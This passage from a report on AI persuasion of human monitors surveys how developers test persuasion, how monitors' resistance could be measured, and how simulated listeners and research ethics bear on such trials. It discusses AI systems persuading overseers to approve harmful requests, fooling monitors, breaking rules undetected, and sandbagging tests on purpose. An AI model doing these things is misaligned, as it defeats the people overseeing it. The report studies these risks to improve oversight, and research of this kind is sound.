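Davidson concedes that the method has several weaknesses. People may not be able to understand some techniques, and an AI may use different ones at work than in the tests. Detectors would miss manipulation by omission, such as never mentioning anything good about a rival group. He also doubts that the method would let people supervise AI systems far more intelligent than themselves, though he thinks it could still help with earlier systems.

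The most serious objection is that the findings would be dangerous. Davidson acknowledged that techniques might leak before defences were ready. A commenter on the proposal argued that criminals, autocrats and advertisers would want them, and that learning to resist a technique may be harder than learning to use it. Teaching the public to resist would also mean revealing the techniques. On this view, researchers might do best to record how easily they found the techniques and then destroy the results.

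Both the benefit and the danger depend on whether powerful hidden techniques exist, and so far there is little sign of them. Giving a manipulative AI a list of psychological tactics did not make it more successful, and much of AI's advantage over expert persuaders seems to come from ordinary factual claims. If that remains true, the research would produce few findings that would be dangerous if leaked, but it would also give detectors little to detect. Researchers could begin with the less risky half of the plan, which is to measure how often existing models fool monitors, without training a model to fool them better.

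### Who should talk to a new model?

Other proposals assume that nobody can reliably detect manipulation, and try to limit how much a persuaded person can do. A developer could run automated tests on a new model first, then let only a few specialists talk to it, none of whom could change code, grant permissions or alter the model. They would work in pairs of people with different backgrounds, and would begin with text before moving on to images, sound and video. Another member of staff would be able to withdraw a released model within a minute.

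Separating conversation from authority makes sense even if wariness offers no protection, because a model that persuades a specialist gains no access by doing so. No experiment has tested this arrangement, however. It is harder to apply to a monitor, whose job is to grant or refuse requests, though she could let a colleague talk to the model and then decide from the evidence the colleague collects. The developer would also lose time. The specialists would still have to report to people with the power to act, so the arrangement depends on a persuaded specialist being much less persuasive than the AI.

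## How can resistance to AI persuasion be measured?

An employer choosing between working arrangements needs to know how often monitors give in under each. The tests that AI developers run before releasing a model mostly measure how far volunteers change their opinions, and one developer uses another AI as the listener, so these tests don't supply that figure.

### What do developers test now?

Anthropic published an early test in April 2024. People rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated the claim again. Anthropic chose topics on which few people had firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time, changed ratings about as much as arguments by people competing for a bonus. These readers had little reason to be wary, and a single message couldn't answer their objections.

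Google's current test measures how conversation with a chatbot affects opinions and behaviour. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 421 paid volunteers talked to a chatbot that had been told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Another 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The researchers compared the two groups' changes in opinion and willingness to sign a petition or donate. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but it was not detectably more effective than the previous model and remained far below the level that would trigger an alert.

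That alert is meant to go off before a model reaches what Google calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The definition sets no numerical cutoff and concerns people who misuse a model. Google has a separate threshold for models that might undermine human control, but it tests those models for stealth and awareness of their situation. In one test, a customer-support agent tries to break rules without an automated checker noticing. A model could do badly on all these tests and still be good at persuading a person to approve something.

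Testing one kind of decision may not be enough. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that in Google's larger experiments, by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI's success in one area did not predict its success in another, and it was least effective on health. A model's record of persuading people about investments or dietary supplements may therefore be little help in predicting whether it could persuade someone to give it access to a server.

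OpenAI has moved away from testing persuasion before release. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, required OpenAI to grade persuasion from "low" to "critical". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed that category and said OpenAI would rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. An outside researcher told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The framework now tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm is instantaneous or can't be undone. Changes in public opinion fit that criterion poorly because they are gradual and often fade, but a monitor's approval of an action can take effect at once and be impossible to reverse.

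New laws have partly brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Manipulation is the only one without severity tiers, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring after release is reasonable for influence operations, which leave traces across many accounts. It would work less well when an AI persuades the person overseeing it, because she thinks she approved a good request and so has nothing to report. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, were biological and chemical threats,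 cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) tests persuasion with MakeMeSay, a game played between two models, with no human listeners. One model tries to get the other to say a codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI calls the game "particularly simple" and concludes that a model this bad at it poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But when Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 on people, it raised the share who agreed with its side by 12 percentage points, so a model can score low in the game and still persuade people.

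Other institutions also treat persuasion as a serious risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists persuasion and manipulation among its seven risk areas. The UK AI Security Institute has taken part in experiments much larger than the developers' own, including the contest between AI and expert persuaders, but the listeners there were also volunteers who had not been warned.

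### Why is an average shift a poor guide?

The average change in belief can hide two very different kinds of listener. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people report their belief after every message from GPT-5, not only before and after the conversation. When the researchers grouped 84 people by how their beliefs changed, 44 had moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average, and the other 40 by about 44 points.

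The average shift for all 84 people is about 23 points, but almost nobody's shift was close to that. Suppose they were monitors who began 50% sure that a request was safe and would approve it at 90%. A 23-point shift would leave them at 73%, so judging by the average, the AI would fail to get approval. But the more persuadable group would end up at about 94% on average, and many of them would approve. The 84 people were not wary, and real monitors would probably move less, but their responses might be just as uneven.

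It also matters when resistance is measured. The people whose views shifted a lot did so early, then went partway back. A survey at the end of the conversation would miss the point when they were most persuaded, which is when a monitor who could approve the request at any moment might approve it.

A test for monitors must measure their decisions as well as any change in their opinions, because the versions of the AI that changed opinions most in the petition experiments did not collect the most signatures.

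### Would Barnes's test be better?

The demanding test Barnes proposed in *Risks from AI persuasion* uses forewarned listeners, which the developers' tests do not. To pass, an AI must get about half of those listeners to trust it more than their other sources.

An AI that passed would be a serious danger to any monitor, because the monitor would probably believe it over a colleague who contradicted it. An AI that failed could still be dangerous. If it won such trust from one listener in 50, it would fall far short of the pass mark, yet an organisation with 50 monitors could expect it to win over one of them. The test also doesn't distinguish deserved trust from undeserved trust. A sensible listener might come to prefer an AI that really was more accurate than other sources, so researchers would also need to check whether listeners followed it when it was wrong.

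Barnes described an easier test, in which an AI assistant gives someone correct information about matters they can check, and they come to rely on it for matters they can't. Barnes gave this a 30% chance of becoming possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, twice the figure for the harder test. The easier test may be closer to a monitor's situation, because a monitor who has approved thousands of an AI system's good requests has had much the same experience. A realistic test would therefore let some monitors work with the AI for weeks before it made a bad request.

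### What would the missing experiment look like?

A better experiment would test several levels of persuasive skill against several levels of wariness. The persuaders might be an old model, a current model slowed to human typing speed, the same model at full speed, and that model choosing the best of a dozen draft replies. Researchers would first test all four on unwarned listeners to measure how much they differ in skill.

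The listeners should be people who check requests for a living. Researchers would randomly give them no warning, a warning, or a warning and a rule that requires independent evidence. If skill offsets wariness, a better persuader should multiply the odds of success by about the same amount in every group. If the rule caps the success rate, better persuaders should succeed more often than weaker ones with unwarned listeners, but about as often with listeners who follow the rule.

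Each listener would approve or refuse a series of requests, with money at stake. For example, they might start with a £50 bonus, losing £10 for every bad request they approve and 50p for every good one they refuse. Without the second penalty, the safest strategy would be to refuse everything. The same AI should argue for both the good and the bad requests, or listeners could learn to spot the bad ones by the style of the argument.

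Deciding how often the bad requests should appear is harder. Someone who sees one every few minutes will probably be more alert than a monitor who sees ten a year among 10,000 requests. But at that realistic rate, researchers would need 300,000 decisions to observe 300 responses to bad requests. They could compromise by making bad requests common for most listeners and rare for one group, to measure how much the rate affects the results.

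### How many trials would it take?

Suppose monitors face 300 bad requests and refuse them all. Their true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because monitors who fail 1% of the time have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after a test with no failures is three divided by the number of trials.

An AI can try repeatedly, so even a 1% failure rate matters. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 2,000, and showing that it is that low would take about 5,800 trials without a failure.

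Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, but decisions by the same person usually resemble each other. If ten monitors each judge 30 requests, and decisions by the same monitor have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 decisions are only about as informative as 77 independent ones. A perfect record would then rule out only failure rates above about 4%. Repeated attempts on the same monitor may not be independent either. If one monitor in 100 always gives in and the others never do, 100 attempts on the same monitor are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

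To compare arrangements, researchers must measure the difference between two failure rates, and the number of people they need depends greatly on the persuader's skill. Consider the invented listener from the comparison of the three curves, who gives in to an average persuader 1% of the time. Suppose one group of monitors is merely wary, so skill can offset their resistance, while another follows a rule that caps the persuader's success at 5%.

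| Persuader's skill above average | Failure rate without the rule | Failure rate with the rule | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 1.6% | 1.5% | 75,000 |
| 1 unit | 2.7% | 2.0% | 8,500 |
| 2 units | 6.9% | 3.2% | 550 |
| 3 units | 17% | 4.2% | 90 |

*Illustrative figures, calculated from unrounded rates. Each person makes one decision, and the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level.*

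The experiment would need only 180 people if the persuader were very strong, but more than almost any study of persuasion has recruited if the persuader were slightly better than average. Researchers who want to know whether a defence works should therefore test it against the best persuader they can get, even if most of the AI systems their monitors meet are weaker.

Evaluators also need to be sure that the persuader is trying. When xAI tested Grok 4.20 for harmful behaviour, the model said in about 9% of cases that it was being tested, and it may have suspected this more often without saying so. A model that wanted to seem harmless could deliberately argue badly. Even a model that is trying may do better with better instructions, so OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. If monitors resist every attempt in a test, this is therefore evidence only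 that they can resist that persuader when it argues as it did in the test.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Simulated listeners would make large experiments much cheaper, and researchers already use them. Google measures how often its models use manipulative tactics partly by having them talk to a chatbot that plays a user. But ordinary language models are poor at imitating how people respond to persuasion. In 2024, Anthropic found that models' ratings of how persuasive arguments were did not correlate well with the arguments' effects on human readers. It suggested that models may favour their own writing or be too willing to agree.

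Moore and colleagues found a similar problem in conversation. They had a language model read transcripts, along with the listener's reported belief at each turn, and score how human the listener seemed. Real people scored 80.0 out of 100, and an ordinary language model playing a listener scored 64.7. The simulated listener did no better when given a map of how the relevant beliefs were connected, scoring 64.2.

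The researchers then built a listener that tracks its beliefs separately from its words. If the main claim is that social media make people stupid, for example, it might also have a belief about whether short videos reduce attention spans. Its software splits each message into claims, and each claim slightly raises or lowers the beliefs it bears on. The software uses the rules of probability to update the main belief from these changes, and a language model writes a reply to match. This listener scored 81.3, about the same as real people.

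Another language model gave the score, so it shows that the conversations looked human to an AI. That is weaker evidence than correctly predicting what people will do. The choice of simulated listener also changed which persuaders seemed best. One naive persuader moved the ordinary language model towards its side but did not move the belief-tracking listener in that direction. A developer that relied on the wrong simulation could therefore approve the more dangerous of two models.

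Even the better simulation imitates volunteers who had no warning and nothing to lose. Before researchers could use it in place of monitors, they would have to show that it matches the decisions of wary people, which requires the human experiment it was supposed to replace. For now, simulations are more useful for choosing which persuaders and arguments to test on people. An accurate simulation would also be risky to share, because a developer could use it to train a persuader on millions of conversations without paying human listeners.

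### Is it ethical to run these trials?

Consent is less of an obstacle here than in most research on manipulation, because participants acting as monitors should know that someone will try to persuade them, whereas telling them would spoil a study of unsuspecting listeners. Researchers can route the requests to a dummy system, so that a wrong approval costs the participant part of a bonus and harms nobody else.

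The remaining risks are to the participants. A persuader that may use any tactic might frighten them, exploit personal details they have shared, or leave them with false beliefs. Part of AI's effect on opinions lasted for months in the contest with expert persuaders, so a brief correction at the end may not be enough, and researchers should check later whether false beliefs remain. Monitors might also worry that their employer will punish them for failing, so the employer should see only the results for the whole group. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, made up of academics from outside the company, approved Google's study. King says Google is still working out how to test manipulation ethically when the stakes are higher, for example in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

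Publishing the transcripts would let others check the results, which nobody can do for the AI-box role-plays. Transcripts could also help train monitors and the AI systems that warn those monitors. Anthropic released all the arguments and their scores from its 2024 test, and Google has released the materials needed to repeat its studies.

But transcripts that record whether each argument worked can also be used to train persuaders. The levers study used past conversations in this way to make freely available models more persuasive. Transcripts of professional monitors giving in would be rarer and probably more useful to an attacker. They may also contain private information about the monitors. Researchers could publish the failure rates, the methods and the conversations in which the AI failed. They could let approved outsiders read, but not copy, the conversations in which it succeeded.
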